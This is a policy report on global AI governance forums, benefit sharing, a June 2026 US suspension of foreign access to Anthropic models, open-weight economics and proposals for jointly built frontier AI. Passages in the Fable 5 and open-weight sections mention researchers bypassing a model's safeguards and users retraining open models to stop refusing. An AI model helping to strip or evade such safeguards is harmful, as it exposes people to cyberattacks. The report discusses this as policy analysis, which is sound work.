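It is too early to tell what WAICO will do. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Xi Jinping did make one concrete promise at the launch, to provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If about 150 developing countries shared these equally, each would get six or seven places a year.

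The American counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025, and ten new partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Chile and Panama. Since the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories have wanted reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Kazakhstan, one of the ten, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, so a country can accept offers from both sides, at least for now.

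### What governments ask for

The United States opposes universal rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, said in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and central control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House instead offers American AI systems for export, volunteers to help install them, and new financing. It defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, and advises countries against aiming for full self-sufficiency.

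Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, represented the United States in Geneva. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), a first-hand account, reports that she wanted industry to be a full partner in setting standards because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. This is largely true, but mainly because the companies hold the information, so it is as good an argument for requiring them to share it as for letting them help write the rules.

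China presents itself as the champion of countries that others leave out. Xi said WAICO answers "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South. Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor WAICO's stated aims include a promise to tell other members what Chinese developers are building.

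The EU put more emphasis on evidence and risk. In its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned of a race to the bottom in which developers pursue technological advances whatever the consequences, and insisted that the Scientific Panel be free of outside pressure. It also said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". A few weeks earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, though the EU didn't mention this.

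Uruguay spoke for the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that issues joint statements with China. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc wants permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of one-off training, and funding for it. It regards the UN as the most legitimate forum, but also wants full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space". This demand could make transparency harder to achieve, because China can also invoke sovereignty to keep inspectors out of its data centres, and a bloc that speaks jointly with China is unlikely to press it to let them in.

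### Does a seat bring influence?

Some countries struggle to send delegates to these meetings. In April the G77 asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries, which resolution 79/325 leaves to voluntary donors. Richardson reports that African representatives in Geneva complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings. Someone proposed an "AI passport" to solve this. The next session is in New York, so many of those experts will need American visas.

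Countries that did attend had some effect on the agenda. Governments had ranked capacity first, and two of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence are largely about capacity. A summit of seven rich countries would be very unlikely to have produced the same list. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa.

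Influence over the agenda hasn't yet led to influence over decisions. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments. They add that researchers and civil society had already documented most of the harms discussed in Geneva, so action is what's missing. They want the Dialogue to develop mandatory disclosures for companies and standards that governments can apply when they buy AI. The purchasing standards are more realistic, since a ministry can refuse to buy a system without anyone else's approval.

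The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, is similarly impatient. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". It makes seven demands:

1. Developing countries should control how others use their national data to train AI, and share in the gains.
2. They should get more finance for infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI.
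3. Countries should expand partnerships for building skills, including among developing countries themselves.
4. Rules should require the sharing of knowledge and technology, together with technical help.
5. Open-source AI should be promoted so that countries can adapt it and avoid depending on one supplier.
6. National rules should be compatible without having to be identical.
7. Developing countries should have a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods.

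The fourth demand would meet the most resistance because it would require companies to hand over what they guard most closely. The seventh would be much easier to carry out, and it bears directly on transparency because whoever designs an evaluation decides what developers have to reveal. The South Centre sets no amounts or deadlines, so nobody could yet measure progress against its list.

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, thinks that even success on these terms could backfire. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's aims are incompatible, because it criticises the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting the rapid spread of AI, which depends on investment from those companies. A country may build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's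 cloud and OpenAI's models. In McNeil's view, the UN treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and does not address who controls that economy.

The argument has some merit. In the same week as the Dialogue, another UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, held its first meeting. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Companies that these governments might want to regulate are therefore helping to set the priorities.

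McNeil is less convincing when he faults the Panel for not recommending reforms, because the General Assembly told the Panel not to be prescriptive. He also concedes that the UN can't force anyone to give up control of chips or models. A government that refused foreign AI until that control was redistributed might wait a very long time. In the meantime, it could reduce its dependence by insisting on contracts that let it switch suppliers, or by using open-weight models, though these can have much weaker safeguards in local languages.

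### Starting small and widening later

Others would begin with smaller coalitions instead of meetings of all countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that such coalitions can avoid gridlock. Some could pool computing power. Others could agree on a narrow problem, such as detecting deepfakes, and write standards that more countries could adopt later. The UN would connect these efforts under what the Geneva meeting called a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House accepts that this approach couldn't bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO.

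Small groups can grow. Pax Silica went from 14 signatories to 24 in about six months, and WAICO went from 29 founding members to 38 in less than four. Both are still well short of a third of UN members, or about 64 states, the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. Joining is also only weak evidence of support for a norm when members hope to get chips, training or access to models.

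A larger problem is that countries that join late usually get the rules as the founders wrote them. Chatham House cites the EU's AI Act as an example of a standard that others could adopt, but Okolo and Raji object to EU rules for this reason. A coalition could reduce this problem by letting new members reopen the text, though this would slow it down somewhat.

Whether speed or broad participation matters more depends on the rule. Kenya and Brazil don't need every country's consent to agree on how to test a chatbot in Swahili and Portuguese. A duty to report on frontier models could start with just the United States and China, but they would have little reason to share the reports with other countries. A universal forum could press them to do so. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless those two countries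 first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

### What the forums have agreed on transparency

These meetings have produced very little about who must disclose what. Resolution 79/325 lists "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" as one of seven topics for the Dialogue to discuss. Transparency ranked high in the written submissions before the Geneva meeting, yet it is not among the co-chairs' four areas of convergence. The G77 calls it "essential" but says principles like this "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can apply them. That condition is reasonable, because few of the bloc's members have anyone to evaluate a model.

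The smaller forums have gone only slightly further. The Bletchley Declaration encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, which is the most that the United States and China have both endorsed in such a text. The OECD's principles also include transparency, and the Hiroshima questionnaire gives companies a way to show it. Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts from Évian a month later didn't mention the Hiroshima process. The Council of Europe's treaty makes transparency a legal standard for countries that ratify it, but it lets them exempt national security and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. It would therefore reveal little about a frontier model that a company doesn't release.

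Under a more demanding proposal from UNCTAD, companies would publish assessments of how their AI affects jobs, human rights and the environment, and explain how their systems work and use data. Reporting would start as voluntary and become mandatory once standards were mature, with fines or limits on deployment for companies that don't comply. The proposal is modeled on the environmental and social reporting that many stock exchanges require, under which a listed company must report or explain why it hasn't. UNCTAD suggests the Global Dialogue as one place to work out common requirements. However, the exchanges and regulators with power over the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, so those governments would have to enforce any requirements agreed there.

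A shared format for incident reports would be easier to achieve by the May session. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that willing countries make their rules minimally compatible by 2027, which Chatham House says would require common terms and incident reporting, among other things. With a shared format, Kenya and Costa Rica could compare similar chatbot failures in their two countries without waiting for the United States or China.

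## How could countries without an AI industry of their own get access to AI?

Taking part in international AI forums does not guarantee that a country's hospitals will have AI they can use. Proposals to widen access are usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. A donor can share resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and training courses. It can also share access to finished models, or the money that AI earns.

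Some people support benefit sharing because they want poorer countries' economies to grow faster. Others want these countries to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own needs. Governments of countries with frontier AI companies may also share AI to win allies, open up markets or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

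These motives favour different kinds of help. Cheap subscriptions to a foreign model may be enough for growth but do little for self-determination. A government that wants influence has a reason to offer help it can withdraw, and recipients should be most wary of that kind.

| What a country gets | Who pays | Who controls it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a closed model over the internet | Users, or a donor who subsidises them | The developer | The developer or its government |
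| Rented chips abroad | Users, or a donor | The cloud company | The cloud company or its government |
| Chips in the country | The government, a donor or an investor | The operator, often a foreign company | The operator; the US can also refuse licences for replacements |
| An open-weight model | The developer pays for training, users for hardware | Whoever runs it | Nobody, once someone has a copy |
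| Money | AI companies or foreign taxpayers | The recipient | The donor, until it has paid |

### A share of the money

Money is the most flexible form of help, because a government can spend it on clinics or roads if it needs those more than AI. But it is hard to get anyone to pay. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if these ever passed a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Signing would cost a company almost nothing, though it could later owe a great deal. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and directed any excess to its nonprofit, but it later dropped the cap.

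An international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Payments would tend to rise as these companies took over more of the economy, though someone would have to pay for the shares first. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the revenue on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so it would be unwise to count on governments doing this.

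Giving countries money has one safety advantage over sharing technology with them. Any kind of benefit sharing can give a country less reason to race, but a payment doesn't bring it closer to the frontier, whereas sharing technology may convince a country that was far behind that it could win.

### The Global Fund

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries get access to AI, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports. The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. According to UN India, Guterres described its $3 billion target as less than one percent of a single tech company's annual revenue. In July, the South Centre was still calling the fund a proposal.

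Three billion dollars is about the price of the chips for one large data centre. At 2025 prices for a small cluster, it would buy 96,000 H100s, but not the building or power supply they need. The largest sites are now several times bigger than that. If the money were split equally between 150 developing countries, each would get $20 million, enough for 640 chips if it bought nothing else.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. In the lowest, tier 0, electricity and internet connections are unreliable and hardly anyone in government or business has AI expertise. Countries in the highest, tier 4, develop their own large models. To leave tier 0, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Investors would usually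 earn too little in the bottom two tiers, so the report suggests using taxes, philanthropy or aid to pay for cloud services and a small amount of local compute.

A country with a few million dollars to start building AI capacity may do better to spend it on data than on chips. In November 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's finding that data has the highest reuse value but currently attracts the least investment. This makes sense because a good collection of Hausa medical conversations can improve many models, while a chip goes out of date. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that AI built for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already brought documented benefits.

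Like the Global Fund, the AI 10 Billion Initiative is an attempt to raise money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began to carry it out in October, starting with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). A development bank can lend to a country that already has some customers for AI. But a loan could be a mistake for a country in tier 0, which would have to repay the money whether or not anyone used the machines.

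### Buying together, or sharing a pool

Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio has proposed a "Gavi for AI", modelled on the alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. He explained the idea at a UN forum in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Gavi has one group to raise the money and account for it, another to decide what to buy, and a third to decide who gets it. Steibel said Gavi now buys more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year.

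Countries could form an alliance to buy chips or cloud time together. Countries that buy together can negotiate better terms, and they need only one team to evaluate contracts. For a ministry with no specialists, sharing that team may well be the larger benefit.

Still, chips are harder to buy than vaccines. A vaccine maker can sell extra doses cheaply to poor countries once it has paid for the research and the factory. Chip production already can't keep up with demand, so a chip maker that offers a discount to Kenya gives up a sale at full price. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI said on the same panel that everyone needs more compute. The alliance would also have to keep paying, because cloud time runs out every month.

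Countries might get cheaper access to AI models by buying it together. Like vaccines, models cost a great deal to develop but fairly little to supply to each extra user, so developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do. As of January 2025, no leading AI developer did so, according to Dennis and colleagues. If a company lowers its prices only in some countries, customers elsewhere may disguise their location to get the discount. A single contract for, say, the health ministries of twenty countries would reduce that risk, because the company would know who its customers were.

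India has set up a public pool of AI chips. The government subsidises the rent on them through its national AI programme, so start-ups and universities can use chips without buying their own. Other countries could copy this on a smaller scale, or India could open its pool to them, which would give them a supplier outside the United States and China. But foreign users would compete with Indian ones for scarce chips, and the Indian government would find it hard to justify making local start-ups wait.

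### Packages from governments and companies

The US and Chinese governments both offer other countries help with AI. The US pledged $100 million under its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in 2024 and now promotes exports of complete American AI systems with financing. Its export bank had little experience with this, having approved nearly $8 million from January 2020 to September 2023 to help countries buy American AI technology, about enough for 256 H100 chips at 2025 prices. China made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Besides the 5,000 training places Xi promised, China can most easily offer models, because Huawei makes too few chips to supply many other countries.

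Companies also sell what they call sovereign AI. A typical package includes a local data centre, chips, a model and training for local staff. OpenAI has a programme called OpenAI for Countries. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya that included an innovation lab in Nairobi. Such packages can bring a country equipment and skills it couldn't have put together by itself.

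Whether a local data centre brings sovereignty depends on the contract. If the model is closed, the developer keeps control of the weights even when the chips are in Nairobi. Foreign law may also bind the operator. A government that wants independence should therefore ask whether it could run another company's model on the same machines, and whether its own engineers could keep them running if the supplier left.

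### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Most people outside the United States and China use AI by connecting to a model on someone else's servers. This is the quickest route and needs no investment, but in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT at all in seven UN member states, including Iran and Venezuela.

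This kind of access can end quickly, as customers learned in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber-defence. The Commerce Department's order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

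The order barred all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, so a clinic that used an older Claude model would not have been affected.

| Who | Barred by the order? | When access returned |
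|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | Yes | 1 July |
| American users of Fable 5 | No, but Anthropic cut them off too | 1 July |
| Selected US organisations using Mythos 5 | Only their foreign staff | From 26 June |
| Foreign partners using Mythos 5 | Yes | After the order ended on 30 June, in coordination with the US government |

The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. So the order took Fable away from foreign defenders, while the US government had no power to restrict Kimi. The government may have had other concerns that it didn't share with Anthropic, but the evidence Anthropic describes looks weak for a worldwide ban.

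The legal reasoning behind the order may matter more than the 19 days without access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In June it treated remote access to a model as an export. The law firm thinks the same reasoning could apply to many other AI services. The order also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country, so a copy of Fable in a "sovereign" data centre in Nairobi would not have been safe from it.

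The European Commission's spokesperson called the decision another illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy's *Why does the Anthropic restriction make sovereign AI harder to ignore* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that people in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, proposed a yearly fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) and called for greater use of open-source and Chinese models. The proposed fund would spend more each year than Guterres hopes to raise for the whole developing world.

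Anthropic got the order lifted by making promises to the US government. It agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the letter quoted by 9to5Mac. It also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Foreign customers got the service back, but none of these promises gave their governments information or warning of any future order.

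### Open-weight models

No government could have withdrawn an open-weight model in this way. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, it can keep patients' data in the country and adapt the model to local needs. The model won't change without warning, and the ministry can keep using it for as long as it has hardware, even if the developer refuses to publish the next version.

Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. The Panel's brief says that countries can adapt an open model using rented compute and carefully chosen local data. In the AfriGuard tests, AfriqueQwen did almost as well on language quality as Google's Gemma, which is more than three times its size. This suggests that local data can largely make up for a model's smaller size, though neither model was good enough for a health service to use unsupervised.

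A model that is free to download still costs money to run. At one byte per weight, AfriqueQwen's 9 billion weights take up 9 gigabytes and fit on a good desktop computer. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the larger model needs 13 of them, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. The two servers would cost about $500,000.

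A government that borrowed that sum for five years at 15% interest would repay about $149,000 a year. Running and cooling the two servers in a hot climate would use about 320,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $48,000 at an illustrative 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $197,000 a year, excluding engineers' pay. Dennis and colleagues put moderate use of a leading model at $18 a month per person at early 2025 prices. At that rate, the servers would become cheaper than renting at about 900 regular users. If renting now costs a tenth as much, the threshold would be about 9,000 users, which could be more than two servers can handle at busy times. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to buy servers.

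Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block harmful ones. Users can't switch these off on Anthropic's servers, but someone running an open model can leave them out. Within weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The developer of an open model can publish a similar fix but can't make anyone install it, and can't recall the copies that criminals already have. Countries with weak cyber-defences would probably suffer much of the harm.

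The risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. An open model that tutors children or translates forms adds little danger, and a ministry can put its own filter in front of it. The case for withholding the weights is much stronger for a model that can break into major operating systems, at least until defenders have had time to fix the flaws. Withholding them would leave poorer countries with somewhat older models for the most sensitive uses.

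Countries without an AI industry of their own would mostly have older models, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay hardly matters for many public services, but it matters much more in cyber-defence, where the attackers may have the newer model.

The leading open models are also Chinese. In the full note of *Dependence Day?* (2026), its response to the June order, the French AI and Digital Council writes that Chinese developers almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If so, American measures to stop distillation could also slow the development of the open models that poorer countries rely on.

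US lawmakers have so far worried mainly about American users. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling the spread of Chinese open-weight models among US companies a security risk. They want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). These recommendations don't bind anyone abroad, but a software company in Nairobi that hopes to sell to US government contractors might avoid Chinese models as a precaution. If the United States produced better open models, other countries would gain a second source.

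### Does a country need machines of its own?

French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Steibel, who wants a Gavi for AI, doesn't think Brazil or any other country necessarily needs its own compute, as long as it has access. They disagree partly because they have different worries. The table compares how three arrangements would fare under several kinds of trouble.

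| What goes wrong | Closed model on foreign servers | Open model on rented foreign servers | Open model on the country's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Service stops | Service continues | Service continues |
| A foreign government blocks cloud access | Service stops | Service stops until the user finds another provider | Service continues |
| The country can't get a licence for new chips | Little effect | Little effect | It can't expand or replace broken chips |
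| An undersea internet cable fails | Service may stop | Service may stop | Service continues inside the country |
| The local grid fails | Users with batteries can continue | Users with batteries can continue | Service stops without a generator |
| The country's only two engineers leave | Little effect | Someone has to replace them | The machines may stand idle |

Local machines protect best against foreign governments and broken cables, but they are exposed to local problems that remote machines avoid. A country with frequent power cuts and few engineers could easily make its health service less reliable by moving it onto its own servers. People may also learn skills from working with local machines that they can't learn from a subscription, but only if students and researchers are given time on them.

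The option in the middle column deserves more attention than it gets. A ministry that uses an open model can keep its own copy, since even a trillion weights fit on an ordinary disk, which costs far less than the chips needed to run the model. If one cloud provider cuts the ministry off, it can take the copy to another, in another country if necessary, provided it has tested the move in advance and its contracts let it take its data along. This would have protected the ministry from the June order at very little cost, though not from a ban on all foreign cloud services.

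Remote access is enough for most uses, as long as the user can switch to another provider. Buying local machines makes more sense for services that must not stop, such as an emergency line, and these may need only a few servers. The UN's suggestion for the bottom tiers, a small local capacity with the cloud for everything else, seems about right. Countries that want to train large models need far more compute and would probably have to share the cost with others.

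### Should access come with conditions?

The United States could, for example, offer Kenya subsidised chips and access to frontier models on condition that Kenya reports AI incidents and follows agreed safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this kind of deal to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the risk of weapons. Access to AI would give countries a reason to join a safety agreement that they might otherwise stay out of for fear that its rules would hold back their own AI industries.

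Conditions can also make donors willing to share more. A cloud provider can check what kind of work customers run on its chips, so a donor could offer a large amount of compute and still find out if someone used it to train a dangerous model. Without such a check, the donor might offer nothing. A country that has to report incidents would also build expertise it needs anyway.

One objection to getting AI from foreign suppliers is the terms they could impose. Many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology. An AI supplier could similarly require a country to use only its cloud or avoid competing models, which would benefit the supplier whether or not it improved safety.

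A recipient also has to trust the donor to honor the deal. If Kenya builds its tax office around a promised model and then loses access to it, the country may be worse off than if it had never accepted. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect the rivalry between the United States and China to make such deals another form of soft power and force poorer countries to choose a side. They cite a precedent from global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't get the benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic.

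Rivalry also limits what a donor can demand. A country that dislikes American conditions can download a Chinese model that has none, and the United States then loses its influence and the incident reports it would have received. Conditions are most effective for things that are hard to get elsewhere, above all large numbers of advanced chips, and safety rules also do the most good there. A ministry that runs a chatbot for farmers poses very little danger to the world, so there is no good reason to require inspections before giving it access.

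Countries should get some kinds of help without conditions. The United States shares data on objects in orbit even with China, because a satellite collision can harm everyone. AI tools that find and fix software flaws should be shared in the same way, since criminals can use a badly defended network in one country to attack others. Mythos 5 was such a tool, and the June order cut off foreign defenders along with everyone else.

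Any conditions on access should bind the supplier too. A country that agrees to report incidents could ask for the test results of the models it uses, as well as notice before a model is withdrawn and time to move to another provider. Kenya has little power to insist on this on its own. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking to India, whose huge market gives it more leverage over AI companies. A group of countries that bought access together could also write these terms into its contract. The US government could still override the contract in an emergency, as it did in June, so the buyers would need to keep an open model ready as a backup.

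## Could countries outside the United States and China build or co-own frontier AI?

A country that only buys access to a frontier model can lose that access overnight, as foreign customers did in June. If it owned part of the model, it could insist on its own copy of the weights. Hardly any country besides the United States and China could pay for a frontier model alone, but several could share the cost. The most likely candidates are the AI bridge powers, countries with strong research but too little compute to lead by themselves.

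### Why training is the part to share

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that train one together can each pay a tenth. Inference costs rise with the number of users, and a country saves nothing by paying for its neighbour's use. Each country could then run the shared model in its own data centres, under its own laws, with as many chips as its users need.

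The article summarises a longer memo by 29 researchers and policy experts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects how much the leading computing cluster and the leading training run will cost each year. The table adds what each of ten countries would pay if they split the cost equally.

| Year | Leading cluster | One tenth | Leading training run | One tenth |
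|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $300 million | $0.5 billion | $50 million |
| 2026 | $5.7 billion | $570 million | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
| 2027 | $10.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $280 million |
| 2028 | $20.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $660 million |

The cost of a run already includes part of the cost of its hardware, so adding the two would count that part twice. Neither figure includes researchers' pay, and a developer must fund many experiments and failed attempts besides the final run.

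Members could also pay in proportion to their national income, as member states do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If one member had half the group's income and nine others split the rest equally, the large member would pay $10.3 billion for the 2028 cluster and the others about $1.1 billion each.

Sharing the cost of a leading cluster mainly delays the point at which it becomes too expensive for each partner. The projection assumes that the leading cluster gets 1.9 times as expensive every year, or ten times as expensive in about three and a half years. At that rate, a tenth of the 2029 cluster would cost $3.9 billion, more than the entire leading cluster cost in 2025.

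The projections are also uncertain, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. They quote a much higher forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, who expected a single training run to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. If he was right, a tenth of the cost of that run would be at least $500 million, not $110 million.

### The Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers have four options: rent closed models, adopt open ones, support national companies, or build a frontier model together. In their view, renting leaves countries dependent, adopting open models keeps them behind, and supporting national companies makes each country pay separately for the same infrastructure. They conclude that only a partnership can reach the frontier at a cost its members can afford.

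The Blueprint lets governments decide who joins, and most of its examples are European. It counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. These figures come from Epoch AI's incomplete list of known clusters. Still, the six countries' listed chips combined are too few for the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples.

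The plan therefore depends on data centres that don't exist yet. The Blueprint projected that five European "gigafactories" would have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The EU now wants seven, but it didn't open its call for them until 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Sites that were still looking for builders in mid-2026 will struggle to be ready in 2027.

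Meanwhile, the leaders have kept building. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If a partnership bought the same amount of computing power every quarter, its share of sales would fall by 60% within a year. The largest operating data centre, Colossus 2 in the United States, had about 946 megawatts for its computers in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is enough for about 740,000 H100s. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have 500,000 in total, although newer chips could do more than an H100.

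Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned capacity is likely to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up will probably take "significantly more investments". The second claim looks safer than the first, because the EU's commitments of just over €20 billion would be roughly enough to pay for the leading cluster of 2028, and the partnership would need another, larger one soon afterwards.

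Supporters of a partnership between countries reply that it wouldn't have to match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier with much less money, and governments could invest in new methods or in making AI more reliable, which hospitals and ministries need anyway. These investments could succeed, but companies with far more compute can copy a successful method if the partnership publishes it.

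The plan also assumes that the United States will keep selling chips to members. Brazil, a plausible member, has needed an American licence for advanced chips since November. The partnership might protect members from losing access to a model, but they could still lose access to the chips needed to build the next one.

### Where the researchers are

The Blueprint's best-known statistic is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Either origin or workplace is enough, so someone born in France who has worked in California for twenty years would count. Abecassis and colleagues took the list of 100 from Google Scholar in October 2025, limiting it to researchers who had tagged themselves with "machine learning".

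The number therefore measures ties to other countries, and is weak evidence of how many of these people would move. Citations also take years to build up, so the list may leave out younger engineers who know how to manage today's largest training runs. The Blueprint proposes to "call home" researchers with good salaries, enough compute and a publicly accountable project. Some would probably come, since many have criticised the secrecy of the large companies. But a lab with too little compute would have trouble keeping them.

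### How the partnership would work

Members would concentrate their best people in a few core facilities instead of giving every country its own. They could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they put in. Governments would supervise the project, but its appointed leaders would make most decisions.

For other countries, the founders' most important decision would be whether to license the models, run them centrally or release the weights. If the founders released the weights, a ministry in Kenya could use the models on the same terms as a ministry in France. If they licensed the models only to members, Kenya would have one more foreign supplier to negotiate with.

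Some of the computing could stay in national data centres. French and British researchers are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, so the data never leave the country. Abecassis and colleagues accept that chips in one place will still perform somewhat better.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is an attractive precedent because its members built machines that none of them could have afforded alone, and other countries' physicists use them too. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a joint laboratory that builds advanced models, and others want one that only does safety research. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) raises the idea for scientists who use AI, in response to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the controversy over how the company obtained and released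 it.

The proposal discussed before the New Delhi summit was a publicly funded research facility controlled by several governments. Bello (2026), in *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, reported that the summit was expected to turn it into a concrete action plan. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set three conditions. Researchers from poorer countries should learn to evaluate AI before they get compute and models, so that they can test advanced systems as well as develop them. Auditors should be able to check that dangerous capabilities can't leak out. Countries in the Global South should own part of the facility, because access to somebody else's would leave them dependent.

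But the summit produced no binding rules, so no government went home with a duty to pay for a joint facility.

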